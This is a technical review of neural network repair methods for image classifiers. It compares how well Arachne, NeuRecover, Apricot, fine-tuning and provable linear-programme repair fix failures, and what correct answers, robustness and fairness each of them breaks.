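| Clothes, Arachne | 8.7% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
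| Clothes, gradient only | 9.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% |

The 3.1% is the figure from the paper's table, not the 0.3% in its text.

Arachne fixed 59% of unseen photographs when it worked on one type of error at a time, but only 7% when the types were mixed. Even the 7% may overstate its reach, because any change to a network flips some answers near the boundary between two labels, and some of those flips correct a mistake by chance. The gradient-only patches fixed more unseen photographs than Arachne's did, but broke nearly twice as many correct answers. Arachne's fitness function in this experiment included every correctly classified test image, so the break rates describe images that the search was designed to keep correct. The damage on new images could be greater.

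The traffic-sign figures from this experiment are inconsistent. Sohn and colleagues reported an accuracy of 97.41% for that network, which means about 327 failures among 12,630 test images. But the tenth of the failures they gave Arachne contained 125, which implies about 1,250 failures and an accuracy of about 90%. The reported net gain of 7.5 correct answers is also consistent with that total. If the network did have about 1,250 failures, Arachne fixed 13.0% of the given failures and about 6.2% of the unseen ones, similar to its result on the photographs.

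You et al. also measured repair on unseen failures of any type in their comparison of 16 methods, so their repair rates are a fairer guide to general use than Arachne's 61.3%.

### Why failures of one type are easier to fix together

A classifier gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. Suppose it labels five cats as dogs, with cat scores that fall short of the dog scores by 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.5 and 3.0. Raising the cat score by 1 on every image fixes the first three. This change does not depend on anything particular to those five photographs, so it should also fix about 60% of the unseen cats whose scores fall short by similar amounts. But it will make the classifier mislabel every dog whose dog score is less than 1 above its cat score.

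If the repair set also contains dogs labelled as cats, raising the cat score makes those errors worse, and lowering it makes the first group worse. With ten labels there are 90 possible confusions, and a random tenth of the failures contains many of them, so no general shift in the scores fixes them all.

Tests of the first version of Arachne provide evidence for this explanation. In their 2019 paper, Sohn and colleagues stopped training a photograph classifier early so that it would make more mistakes, then gave Arachne five failures at a time. Arachne fixed 49% of them on average when all five were cats labelled as dogs, and 18% when they were of random types.

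Arachne also selected the same weights more often when it repaired failures of one type than when it repaired random failures. It chose about five or six weights in each of 30 runs, so runs with no overlap would have produced about 165 different weights. It chose 86 different weights for cats labelled as dogs and 145 for random failures.

A patch based on five cat images reduced this error by 27.5% among all the training images and by 21.3% among the test images. On average, the patch corrected the network's output on 106 test images, 90 of them cats, and made it wrong on 98 others, 51 of them dogs. Sohn and colleagues conclude that Arachne patches a network "by shifting its internal priority, rather than via learning". The large loss of accuracy on dogs in the α experiment suggests that the later version behaves the same way.

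Sohn and colleagues also retrained the same classifier on the same inputs. This corrected 549 test images and broke 452, spread over all ten labels. Retraining fixed many more unseen failures than Arachne did, including more than twice as many cat images, and produced a larger net gain. But the classifier had not finished training, so almost any further training would have helped it. With Arachne, a developer can at least predict which labels will lose accuracy.

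*Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025), which advocates causal methods, argues that conventional repairs, such as fine-tuning, reach poorly because they rely on statistical correlations. Arachne's results suggest a simpler cause, at least for small patches. Fixing one failure tends to fix another if the same change to the weights would help both, but if they need opposite changes, no choice of weights based on the first will help the second.

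### Repairing one failure after another

Developers may want to fix failures in a deployed network one at a time, as they find them. In the 2019 paper, Sohn and colleagues tried this on a fully trained photograph classifier. They randomly picked 20 failures from one half of the test set and ran Arachne on them one at a time, starting each repair from the network as patched so far. Each search also used 200 training images that the network classified correctly, to protect existing behaviour.

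Arachne succeeded in 15 of the 20 attempts without breaking any of the 200 protected images. Over the 15 patches, however, accuracy fell from 100% to 98.9% on the training data and from 72.3% to 70.0% on the other half of the test set. That half has 5,000 images, so repairing 15 failures added about 115 errors there.

The 200 protected images were too few to reveal this damage. Training accuracy fell by about 0.07 points per patch, which would break an average of 0.15 images among 200. A developer would need thousands of correct inputs to notice damage this small from a single patch, but it accumulates over many patches.

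The patches also varied in their effects. The tenth repair fixed a horse that the network had labelled as a car. It also corrected more than 30 unseen horses and raised accuracy by 0.28 points, although the network then misclassified some deer. The eighteenth repair fixed a deer labelled as a bird, but it disrupted many other labels and lowered accuracy by 0.64 points. A single failure sometimes leads to a useful general correction, but the developer cannot tell in advance which failures will. Sohn and colleagues describe the decline as gradual and recommend patches only as a stopgap until retraining is possible. They did not repeat this experiment in the later paper, although the newer fitness function protects far more correct inputs and might reduce the losses.

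### Failures from another source

The images a developer uses for repair may come from different conditions than the images that cause failures later. For example, a testing tool may add synthetic rain while the real problem is a dirty lens. Wang and colleagues' retrained networks did much worse on images from other testing tools than on the attacks they had trained on.

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues tested whether networks trained on one kind of image distortion could handle others. They sorted ImageNet photographs into 16 everyday categories, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They then trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, such as blur, low contrast or noise, and tested every network on all of them.

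Each network beat human observers on the distortion it had trained on, but training on one distortion did not generally help with others, and sometimes did harm. The most striking case involves two kinds of noise that people find similar. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on either one performed close to random guessing on the other.

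Geirhos and colleagues then trained two networks on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both networks reached high accuracy on all eight conditions they had trained on. On the noise they had not trained on, their accuracy was only 11% to 14%, while a network trained on that noise reached more than 70%.

These networks trained on distorted images from the start, so they had far more opportunity to adapt than a repair allows. It would be surprising if changing a few weights helped with more kinds of unseen distortion, though the experiment did not test this. The noise was also strong, and weaker distortions might transfer better. On most of the distortions, people did better than networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though people had never seen many of them before. A general ability to cope with distortions is therefore possible, even if these networks did not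 learn it.

By contrast, when Yu and colleagues used DeepRepair to repair their weakest network for one corruption, the network improved about as much on others. The results may differ because DeepRepair mixes several altered versions of each training image, while Geirhos and colleagues applied one distortion at a time.

Similarity between the corruptions also seems to matter. *REDACT* (2026) tests control systems for walking robots that use a depth camera, which records the distance to each point. The researchers trained an existing type of network separately on each of four corruptions (two kinds of noise, missing patches, and simulated vines in front of the camera) and tested each version on all four. Training on either kind of noise helped with both, probably because both disturb depth values across the whole image. Gains on the other corruptions were uneven.

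The same study proposes a new design for the control system. Trained without any corrupted images, it handled the unfamiliar corruptions better than the older networks that had trained on a different corruption. Training the new design on images with missing patches improved its performance on missing patches but worsened it on one of the two kinds of noise. A better design may therefore help more in unfamiliar conditions than additional failures of a known kind, but repair methods that keep the network's structure fixed cannot change the design.

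Some researchers now hold out whole corruption types instead of individual images. *BIRD* (2025) uses 19 kinds of image corruption, 15 for training and four for testing. This is a harder test than new images with a familiar corruption, but it is easier than it may look because each test corruption belongs to a category that also appears in training. For example, Gaussian blur appears only in the test, but the network has already trained on defocus blur and three other blurs.

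Resistance to attacks can also fail to carry over to new classes. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studies models that match images with text, which it tunes to resist deliberately altered images by training a small set of input vectors. Tuning on one group of classes lowered the loss under attack more for those classes than for new ones, at every learning rate and training length tested. With the study's own method, accuracy under attack was 27.48% on the classes used for tuning and 15.65% on new classes. Much of this gap exists without any attack, since accuracy on unaltered images was 60.04% and 38.98%. An attack designed against this method lowered accuracy on the tuning classes to 23.62%, so the standard attack had missed some failures.

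### Training on failures for too long

Adversarial training takes the idea of learning from failures to its limit. At each step, an attack changes the training images to cause the largest loss it can find for the current network, and training then reduces that loss:

minimise, over the weights, the sum over training images of (largest loss from any allowed change to the image)

The attack creates new failures throughout training, but always from the same training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that if training continues for too long, the network becomes less and less resistant to attacks on other images.

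After the usual first cut in the learning rate, the networks' error on attacked test images fell briefly and then rose, while their error on attacked training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting. The table shows the share of test images the networks got wrong under attack, when each pixel could change by up to 8/255 of its range, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Images | Lowest error during training | Error at the end of training |
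|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| Photographs, 10 labels | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| Photographs, 100 labels | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In ordinary training, by contrast, accuracy on unseen images usually keeps improving or levels off. Larger networks did better under attack overall, but they also overfitted. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly did not prevent overfitting.

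The best simple remedy was early stopping. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images, measured the network's error on them under attack during training, and kept the version that did best. On the ten-label photographs, this gave a smaller network an error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the best version chosen using the test set. Penalties on large weights, masking out part of each image, and blending pairs of images all did worse, with errors between 48.8% and 55.2%.

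Only a large amount of new data did clearly better than early stopping alone. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labeled by an ordinary classifier and stopped early, which reduced the error to 40.2%. Early stopping also matched the gains of nearly all the newer training methods they examined, so many published improvements may have come partly from the choice of when to stop.

Later studies confirm that the problem persists. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) shows it on the same photographs, where it was severe when attacks could change pixels by up to 8/255 and much milder at 2/255. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports that it also affects training against shifts in the whole data distribution rather than changes in individual images. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes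 a wider, persistent problem in which error under attack can be low on training images but high on test images. It also cites work showing that networks can need far more labelled data to resist attacks than to reach ordinary accuracy.

One explanation is that the network memorises examples it cannot learn from. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tested this by dividing the training images into a learnable and an unlearnable set and shuffling the labels of the unlearnable ones. The network still learned to give nearly all of these images their new, mostly wrong labels under attack. Its accuracy under attack on test images rose and fell almost exactly as it did with the correct labels, so it had apparently learned nothing useful from the unlearnable images in either case. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images sharply reduced test accuracy.

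Repair sets may be especially prone to this problem, because they contain only inputs that the network got wrong after full training. Some of these inputs are probably ambiguous or unusual, like the badly written digits that Tanno and colleagues found in their training data. A method with enough freedom to change the weights can memorise the right answers for such inputs without getting better at any others. To detect and limit this, a developer must keep some failures out of the repair set and stop the repair when the repair rate on those failures stops rising.

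## How do repair methods compare, and what do they break?

For several years nobody could rank the repair methods, because each had been evaluated on different data. Apricot was tested only on the CIFAR-10 photographs, GenMuNN only on handwritten digits, and DISTRREP only on a dataset of driving scenes. The broadest comparison available is a 2026 ICSE study by You and colleagues, which ran 16 methods on the same five classifiers with the same data split and counted the answers that each repair broke as well as those it fixed.

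The comparison by You and colleagues covers 16 of the 36 published repair methods they collected. They dropped one for its age and 19 because they could not reproduce or adapt them. Of the 16, six are model-level, two are layer-level and eight are neuron-level.

### The setup

The five networks range from a very small one to a large one.

| Images | Network | Layers | Labels | Accuracy before repair | Repair set | Test set |
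|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet5 | 8 | 10 | 97.90% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Faces (UTKFace) | FaceNet | 11 | 2 | 90.33% | 1,976 | 1,976 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | VGG16 | 42 | 10 | 86.22% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Photographs, some without colour (CIFAR-10S) | ResNet18 | 69 | 10 | 65.54% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Photographs (ImageNet) | DenseNet121 | 249 | 1,000 | 71.70% | 25,000 | 25,000 |

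You et al. first checked that they could reproduce each method's published results, then applied it to these networks. When a method needed extra data, they took it from the repair set. They did not use the validation or test sets for repair, and they ran every method three times on each network.

The strict separation was a response to data leakage, in which information from the test set influences the repair or the choice between repairs. The new study cites the papers on FSGMix and DeepRepair as examples. Choosing between repairs by test score can make an ineffective method appear to work. Suppose a method has no real effect on accuracy, and each attempt fixes about 50 of 5,000 test images and breaks about 50 others. The net change varies by chance, typically by about 10 images. A researcher who makes ten attempts and keeps the one with the best test score will on average see a gain of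 about 15 images, or 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, FSGMix raised accuracy on the digits by 0.15 points in the new study.

Near-duplicate images can also cause leakage. DeepRepair corrupted every photograph at several strengths and then split the failures at random, so the same photograph could appear in light fog among the repair images and in heavy fog among the test images.

The new design has its own weakness on ImageNet. You et al. used a pretrained network and took their 50,000 validation images from the ImageNet training data. The network had probably seen those images, so its accuracy on them is a poor guide to which repair will do best on new ones. The test images do not have this problem.

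### How much the methods fixed

Of the 80 combinations of 16 methods and five networks, You and colleagues got usable results from 63. In ten of the others, the method did not suit the network or the data. NeuRecover, for example, needs earlier saved versions of the network, which they did not have for ImageNet. Two more attempts failed, one because the method ran out of memory. In the last five, the repair cut accuracy by more than 10%, and they marked the network as corrupted.

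| Level | Methods | Usable cases | Average repair rate | Average relative change in accuracy | Average negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | +0.17% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | −0.50% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | −1.01% | 1.72% |

Model-level methods had the highest average repair rate and were the only group to raise accuracy on average. But these averages leave out the five corrupted networks, all of which came from model-level methods (three from Editable Training and one each from Apricot and HybridRepair). If each counted as a loss of exactly 10%, the model-level change in accuracy would be about −1.5%, the worst of the three groups. However, a developer would notice such a collapse on the validation set and keep the old network, so it is fairer to count the five cases as no repair. The average repair rate is then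 about 12%, which is still the highest.

Only 11 of the 63 cases met the modest goal of fixing more than 5% of the errors without any loss of accuracy, and ten of those 11 were model-level.

Methods that fixed many errors usually changed a great many answers. You et al. give Editable Training as an example, with a repair rate of 36.49% and a negative flip rate of 12.39%. These figures fit its result on CIFAR-10S, where the network was wrong on 34.46% of the images. Editable Training fixed about 12.6 images in every 100 and broke about 12.4, so about a quarter of the answers changed and accuracy barely moved. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights, neither fixed nor broke anything on four of the networks.

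I-REPAIR, which trains only the weights that most affect the failures, had one of the worst trade-offs. On CIFAR-10 it fixed 19.59% of the errors, or 2.7 of every 100 images, but broke 7.4 of every 100, so accuracy fell by almost five percentage points. Changing only some of the weights therefore does not by itself protect the rest of a network's behaviour.

The comparison does not control for extra training data. HUDD's best result was a gain of about 5% in accuracy on CIFAR-10S, but it trained on images from the repair set. None of the 16 methods is plain fine-tuning on the same images, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from HUDD's choice of images. In HUDD's own evaluation, randomly chosen images gave most of the benefit.

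The methods differ more clearly in running time. On the CIFAR-10 network, a repair took about 227 hours with Apricot, which trains 20 sub-models, compared with 19 minutes with Arachne and 13 minutes with FSGMix. Editable Training took 323 hours on CIFAR-10S.

### Weaker repairs on larger networks

Apricot fixed more than 70% of the errors on the digits and raised accuracy by 1.18%. On CIFAR-10S, it fixed 2.62% of the errors and accuracy fell slightly, and on ImageNet it ruined the network. You et al. conclude that current methods suit small networks better. They add that methods based on fine-tuning or retraining, such as FSGMix, DeepRepair and HUDD, kept relatively high repair rates on ImageNet without losing accuracy, while search-based methods fixed almost nothing.

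Size may not be the only reason, because the larger networks also had harder tasks. Each dataset came with only one network, so the study didn't test size and difficulty separately. The number of labels probably matters a lot for methods that change a few weights. Arachne works best on many failures of one type, but ImageNet's 1,000 labels allow 999,000 types of confusion. Its repair set holds roughly 7,000 failures, so few can be of the same type.

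Arachne's results on four of the networks show the decline. The table uses the accuracy identity to calculate the images fixed per 100, multiplying the share of wrong answers by the repair rate.

| Network | Wrong before repair | Repair rate | Fixed per 100 images | Broken per 100 images | Reported change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2.10% | 12.70% | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.15 points |
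| CIFAR-10 | 13.78% | 5.42% | 0.75 | 0.75 | −0.01 points |
| CIFAR-10S | 34.46% | 4.29% | 1.48 | 1.63 | −0.15 points |
| ImageNet | 28.30% | 0.34% | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.02 points |

On all four, Arachne broke at least about as many answers as it fixed. These figures, like DeepRepair's on the digits, are consistent only if the repair rate is a share of the wrong answers, not of all inputs. The results also varied a good deal between runs. The standard deviation of the CIFAR-10 repair rate was 2.99 points, more than half the average rate.

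### Why Arachne's own figure is so much higher

Arachne's 5.42% on CIFAR-10, measured by You and colleagues, is less than a tenth of the 61.3% that Sohn and colleagues reported. Sohn and colleagues counted only unseen failures of the one type that each patch targeted, whereas You and colleagues divided by failures of every type.

The same repair can have a rate of 71% for one type of error and about 5% for all errors. In Sohn and colleagues' test with cats that a small photograph classifier had labelled as dogs, Arachne fixed 74 of about 104 in the unseen half of the test images, or 71%. The classifier's accuracy was 72.49%, so it made about 1,375 errors of all kinds on that half, and the 74 repaired cats are 5.4% of them. The match with the 5.42% on CIFAR-10 is a coincidence, because the networks differ and the calculation ignores other answers that the patch changed.

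The ranking of methods also depends on the test. Apricot fixed only 10.2% of the unseen failures in Sohn and colleagues' one-type test, but about 37% of the errors on CIFAR-10 in You and colleagues' study, judging by its accuracy and negative flip rate. In that study, it had its usual settings and all the errors to work on. It also broke 5.4 images in every 100, seven times as many as Arachne.

### Effects on robustness and fairness

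A repair can leave accuracy unchanged and still make a network easier to attack. You and colleagues tested this by making small deliberate changes to the test images and measuring the attack success rate, the share of images that the repaired network got right before the change and wrong after it. HUDD made every network more vulnerable. Among the neuron-level methods, Arachne did worst, with one of the three poorest results on three of the five networks. Editable Training did not make any of the networks it repaired noticeably more vulnerable, and on the digits it cut the attack success rate by about 80%.

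You et al. suggest that HUDD and Arachne suffer from robust overfitting because they learn from few failures. This is a guess, because Rice et al. observed robust overfitting in networks trained on attacked images, which neither method uses.

The large improvements should also be treated with caution. After Apricot's repair, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was 20.90% and accuracy was 85.93%, so the network was still right on about 65% of the images under attack. Rice and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks of apparently the same size on the same kind of photograph, and their best network trained without extra data was right on 56.8%. A repair that never used an attacked image is unlikely to do better. Either the attack in the new study was weaker, or the repair made the network more resistant to this particular attack without making it much safer.

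For fairness, You and colleagues measured how differently the networks treat two groups: white and coloured people would be one example, but their measure works for any attribute, and they applied it to race in the face images and to colour in the CIFAR-10S photographs. The measure is

unfairness = ½ × (gap between the groups in false positives + gap between the groups in true positives)

INNER improved fairness by 33.66% on the faces and 8.23% on CIFAR-10S. 3M-DNN, a layer-level method that uses a verification tool to look for the smallest change that corrects given inputs, had the worst result, making unfairness on the faces 44.06% worse.

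These percentages are large because the starting value was tiny. Unfairness on the faces was about 0.020 before repair, 0.013 after INNER and 0.029 after 3M-DNN. The test set has only 1,976 faces, or about 500 for each combination of true label and group if the combinations are equally common, so the 0.009 increase after 3M-DNN would correspond to four or five faces in each. This is weak evidence that either method affects fairness in general.

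### Combining the old network with the new one

You et al. also tried to reduce the damage from repair by combining the answers of the old and repaired networks. The simplest way is soft voting, which averages the two networks' probabilities for each label. Here are the probabilities that each network gives to "cat" for three photographs of cats, when the only other label is "dog".

| Old network | Repaired network | Average | Result |
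|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (right) | 0.4 (wrong) | 0.65 | The damage disappears |
| 0.4 (wrong) | 0.8 (right) | 0.60 | The repair survives |
| 0.1 (wrong) | 0.6 (right) | 0.35 | The repair is lost |

Voting works well when each network is more confident on the inputs it gets right. If the old network was confidently wrong, its answer may outweigh the repaired network's.

They tested two forms of voting and three methods that first adjust for each network's uncertainty. In the example they show, a face-data network repaired with Apricot, the combinations lowered the negative flip rate, unfairness and the attack success rate, while accuracy stayed fairly high. They report similar trends in four other cases, which cover the remaining datasets. This approach requires running two networks on every input, and as You and colleagues point out, it reduces the side effects of a bad repair without addressing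 their cause.

They also found that HybridRepair and Apricot fixed largely different images. Combining the two repaired networks might therefore correct more failures than either does alone, but they left this for future work.

### Repairs designed to break less

A developer could instead choose a repair method that is cautious from the start. NeuRecover (2022) aims for this by comparing the final network with an earlier version to decide which weights to leave alone. To evaluate it, Tokui and colleagues split the original training data into one part for training and one for repair, and kept the test images for the final score. They tested three network designs on three datasets, after five and ten epochs of training, for a total of 18 cases.

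NeuRecover broke at most 9.2% of the correct answers, while Tokui and colleagues' copy of the first version of Arachne broke up to 39.7%. But NeuRecover raised accuracy in only seven of the 18 cases, and Arachne in one. Tokui and colleagues also retrained each network from scratch, adding the failures and some correct cases from the repair part. They report these results for the nine networks with ten epochs, and accuracy rose on all nine. Retraining also broke fewer answers than NeuRecover on three of the nine, so NeuRecover did not consistently do less damage.

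Its case is stronger for repairs aimed at one label. Tokui and colleagues targeted cats in the CIFAR-10 photographs and shirts in the clothes images, each of which the networks often confused with one other label. The table converts their reported rates to approximate numbers of test images. Each cell gives the number of targeted failures that the method fixed, then the number of correct answers that it broke anywhere in the test set.

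| Images and network | Targeted failures | NeuRecover | Arachne (2019 version) | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 8 layers | 448 | 56 / 131 | 169 / 483 | 161 / 945 |
| Photographs, VGG16 | 339 | 16 / 40 | 113 / 301 | 59 / 400 |
| Photographs, VGG19 | 604 | 36 / 117 | 298 / 1,369 | 57 / 493 |
| Clothes, 8 layers | 293 | 24 / 49 | 56 / 262 | 66 / 284 |
| Clothes, VGG16 | 243 | 5 / 25 | 23 / 67 | 37 / 256 |
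| Clothes, VGG19 | 415 | 8 / 17 | 292 / 1,319 | 38 / 192 |

NeuRecover broke far fewer answers than the others, and never more than about 2% of the correct ones, but it also fixed few of its target failures. With VGG16 on the clothing images, it fixed about five of 243 target failures and broke about 25 correct answers. Its accuracy there still rose a little because it also fixed about 33 other failures.

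Retraining broke many more answers, but it also fixed many outside the targeted label, so overall accuracy changed little or improved. Even within one label, many answers become right while many others become wrong, which Tokui and colleagues call a shuffling effect. Engineers who must examine each failure and explain why it is acceptable have to repeat that work when the set of failures changes.

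The results of You et al. contradict the claim that NeuRecover breaks less than Arachne. They could run both methods on three networks, and NeuRecover had the higher negative flip rate on all three.

| Network | NeuRecover | Arachne |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1.38% | 0.41% |
| Faces | 0.96% | 0.17% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.37% | 0.75% |

The likely explanation is that they used the later version of Arachne, not the 2019 design that Tokui and colleagues had copied.

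### An attempt at repair without any new errors

Some customers want repairs to introduce no new errors. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2023), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues tried to meet this demand at Fujitsu. They explain that many customers are not IT experts and expect the same guarantees as for ordinary software. The network they tried to repair sorted car images into seven classes for possible use in security. It had 28 layers, and the company had collected 10,186 images for training, validation, repair and testing.

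Nobody had saved earlier versions of the network, so they could not use NeuRecover itself. They used a simplified version, NeuRecoverLite, which looks for weights that strongly affect the failures and leaves out those that strongly affect the correct cases. Half of its starting candidates use the original weights, so the search begins close to a network that breaks nothing. Leaving out terms for the loss, its fitness function is

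fitness = share of failures fixed + α × share of sampled correct inputs kept

An optional rule sets the fitness to zero if the patch breaks even one of the sampled inputs.

Nakagawa and colleagues tried three repairs: one for partly hidden cars, one for cars seen from the front or back, and one for the same views after a simulated change in the data that made them rare in training and common later. They adjusted the settings by hand, tried 66 combinations and ran each ten times.

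For the hidden cars, the repair kept overall accuracy from falling but could not avoid breaking some individual answers. The paper attributes this to the many ways a car can be hidden. For the front and back views, some settings broke nothing, but they improved accuracy only slightly, and even less after the simulated change in data. When no new errors were allowed on either the training or the test images, the repair fixed very few failures, such as none or one. Some settings barely changed the weights.

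A larger α meant fewer broken answers and also fewer repairs. Surprisingly, the search broke more answers when Nakagawa and colleagues doubled the number of sampled correct inputs from 500 to 1,000. They reason that the larger sample lowers the penalty for each broken input. With α = 6, the penalty falls from 6 ÷ 500 = 0.012 to 6 ÷ 1,000 = 0.006. However, a patch that breaks 1% of correct inputs would have the same total penalty of 0.06 in both cases, because it would break about five inputs in the smaller sample and ten in the larger one. The difference may be due to chance, as they compared only one pair of settings.

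Nakagawa and colleagues report the results with the fewest broken test images. If they used those images to choose among the 66 settings, a result with no new errors may partly reflect the number of settings tried, which is the leakage problem again. Even without leakage, a repair that breaks none of 1,000 correct test images could still have a true break rate as high as 0.3%. They accept that they cannot guarantee the network's behaviour on unknown data, but they see value in ensuring that the known problems are gone and the known correct answers remain.

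### Predicting which answers a repair will change

Developers might avoid some wasted effort if they could predict the effects of a repair. Ishimoto, Matsui and colleagues, in *An Initial Analysis of Repair and Side-effect Prediction for Neural Networks*, studied this for Arachne in 2023. They used classifiers for clothes, photographs and traffic signs, and repaired the three most frequent types of error in each, which gave nine patched networks. For every test image they then recorded four properties of the original network's answer:

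- the entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many labels
- the gap between the two highest probabilities
- the probability of the correct label
- the loss

Arachne tended to fix errors that the network had made with low confidence, and to break correct answers that the network had been unsure about. Both tendencies are consistent with a patch that moves the boundary between labels.

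Ishimoto and colleagues trained simple statistical models that use the four properties to predict the changes. The models predicted broken answers better than repaired ones, with average AUCs of 0.931 and 0.768 respectively (guessing would give 0.5).

The scores have two limitations. Arachne had used the same test images to make its patches, so the models predict what happens to images that the repair has already seen. Ishimoto and colleagues also balanced the data, with 580 broken images and 580 unbroken ones, whereas a real repair breaks only a small share. Their average recall and precision imply that the models flag about 91% of the broken images and about 16% of the unbroken ones. If a repair breaks 100 of 10,000 correctly classified images, the models would flag about 91 broken images and nearly 1,600 unbroken ones, so only about one warning in 18 would be right. A developer could still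 find most of the damage by checking just the flagged images, about a sixth of the total.

The finding also points to a weakness in voting. Soft voting undoes damage best when the old network was confident, but Arachne mostly breaks answers the old network was unsure about.

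## Can a repair be proved to hold beyond the failures found?

With all the methods described so far, developers learn what a repair fixed or broke by trying the new network on more inputs. Provable repair methods start with conditions that the repaired network must meet and search for weights that satisfy them all. For a classifier, the condition on one input is that the right label gets the highest score. A point-wise repair meets such conditions for a list of inputs. A region-wise repair meets them for every input in a defined region, such as all versions of a photograph in which each pixel has changed by at most a small amount. Nobody can run a network on infinitely many inputs, so a region-wise repair needs a mathematical proof.

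### Turning a repair into a linear programme

Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass a positive number on unchanged (the neuron is on) and turn a negative one into zero (the neuron is off). While the same neurons stay on, the network only multiplies and adds. But changing a weight alters the values a neuron passes on and can also switch the neuron on or off. A solver that has to consider every combination of on and off soon runs out of time. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) reports that an earlier method repaired only three inputs in a few days on a small network for aircraft.

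Sotoudeh and Thakur separate the two effects by keeping two copies of the network. They explain the idea with a tiny example that has one input, x. For x between 0 and 2, only two of its neurons matter:

output = −A + B, where A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(x − 1)

The output is −0.5 at x = 0.5, where neuron B is off, and −1.5 + 0.5 = −1 at x = 1.5. If B's weight on x goes from 1 to 2, B computes ReLU(2x − 1), which rises twice as fast but also switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1.

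The repaired network contains two copies of the original. One keeps the original weights and only determines which neurons are on. The other uses those on/off settings to compute the output, and the repair changes only this copy's weights. Before any repair the two copies are identical, so together they give the same answers as the original network.

Suppose the output should be between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. Let a be the change to the weight in neuron A and b the change to the weight in neuron B. Because the on/off settings are fixed, the outputs are

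output at 0.5 = −0.5 − 0.5a

output at 1.5 = −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b

The condition at 0.5 requires a to be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the condition at 1.5 requires b to be at least 1.7 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.13. These values give outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2, and no other solution has a smaller total change. (The solver could also alter the constant −1 in neuron B, but that would take a larger change.)

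The same new weights would not work in an ordinary network. Neuron B would compute ReLU(2.13x − 1), which is slightly above zero at x = 0.5, so it would switch on and the output would be −0.73, outside the permitted range. The unchanged copy prevents this by keeping B off until x = 1.

Conditions of this kind form a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves efficiently even with many thousands of variables. The solver either returns the smallest change to the chosen layer that meets every condition or shows that none exists. Fine-tuning cannot show that no repair exists, so a developer whose attempt fails does not know whether another learning rate would have worked. The method handles one layer at a time because changes to two layers multiply each other, making the problem nonlinear.

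The smallest change in the weights may not be the smallest change in the network's behaviour. The repair guarantees correct behaviour only on inputs with a condition attached, so Sotoudeh and Thakur also put some correctly classified inputs in the repair set.

### Point-wise repair of difficult photographs

In their largest experiment, Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet, an ImageNet classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 weights, after reducing its output to nine classes. Before the repair, it correctly classified 93.6% of about 500 ordinary photographs from these classes, but only 18.6% of 752 natural adversarial examples, which are photographs that modern networks commonly misclassify. For example, it labelled a fox squirrel as a sea lion with 99% confidence.

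They tried to repair each of ten layers, using 100, 200, 400 or all 752 of the difficult photographs. With up to 400, the solver found a repair in every layer. With 752, it found a repair in seven layers, proved that no repair existed in two, and ran out of time on the last. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network lost on the ordinary photographs. PRDNN is their tool, and the fine-tuning columns are for two batch sizes.

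| Difficult photographs | PRDNN, best layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| 200 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 400 | 5.1 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| 752 | 5.3 | 15.4 | 13.4 |

PRDNN lost less than half as much accuracy as fine-tuning in every row. With all 752 photographs, repairing its best layer took eight and a half minutes, while fine-tuning took between one and three hours. But the PRDNN column shows results for the layer that lost the least accuracy on these same photographs, which is a form of leakage, and repairing an early layer could reduce accuracy much more.

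Anyone can check a point-wise guarantee by running the repaired network on the listed inputs. The fine-tuned networks also passed this check, correcting every photograph they were given. Unlike fine-tuning, the linear programme finds the smallest change to a layer that corrects the inputs, or proves that the layer cannot be repaired.

The experiment does not show whether the repair helped with other difficult photographs. Sotoudeh and Thakur did not build a generalisation set because these images have no common feature that a repair could be expected to learn. Still, they could have tested the repair made with 400 photographs on the 352 others of the same kind. Their cautious version of fine-tuning hints at what such a test might show. It held back a quarter of the repair images and stopped when accuracy on those held-back images began to drop. The resulting network classified at most 28%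 of the repair images correctly, so learning some of these photographs apparently did little for the rest.

### From points to lines and planes

The two-copy design also makes some region-wise repairs possible. Suppose the output of the tiny network should stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. Over this interval its graph is two straight lines that meet at x = 1, where the output is −1. A straight line stays within the output limits if both of its ends do, so conditions at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 cover all the points in between. Lowering the weight in neuron A by 0.2 gives outputs of −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, which meet all three conditions. This works because the unchanged copy keeps the lines meeting at x = 1 when the weight changes.

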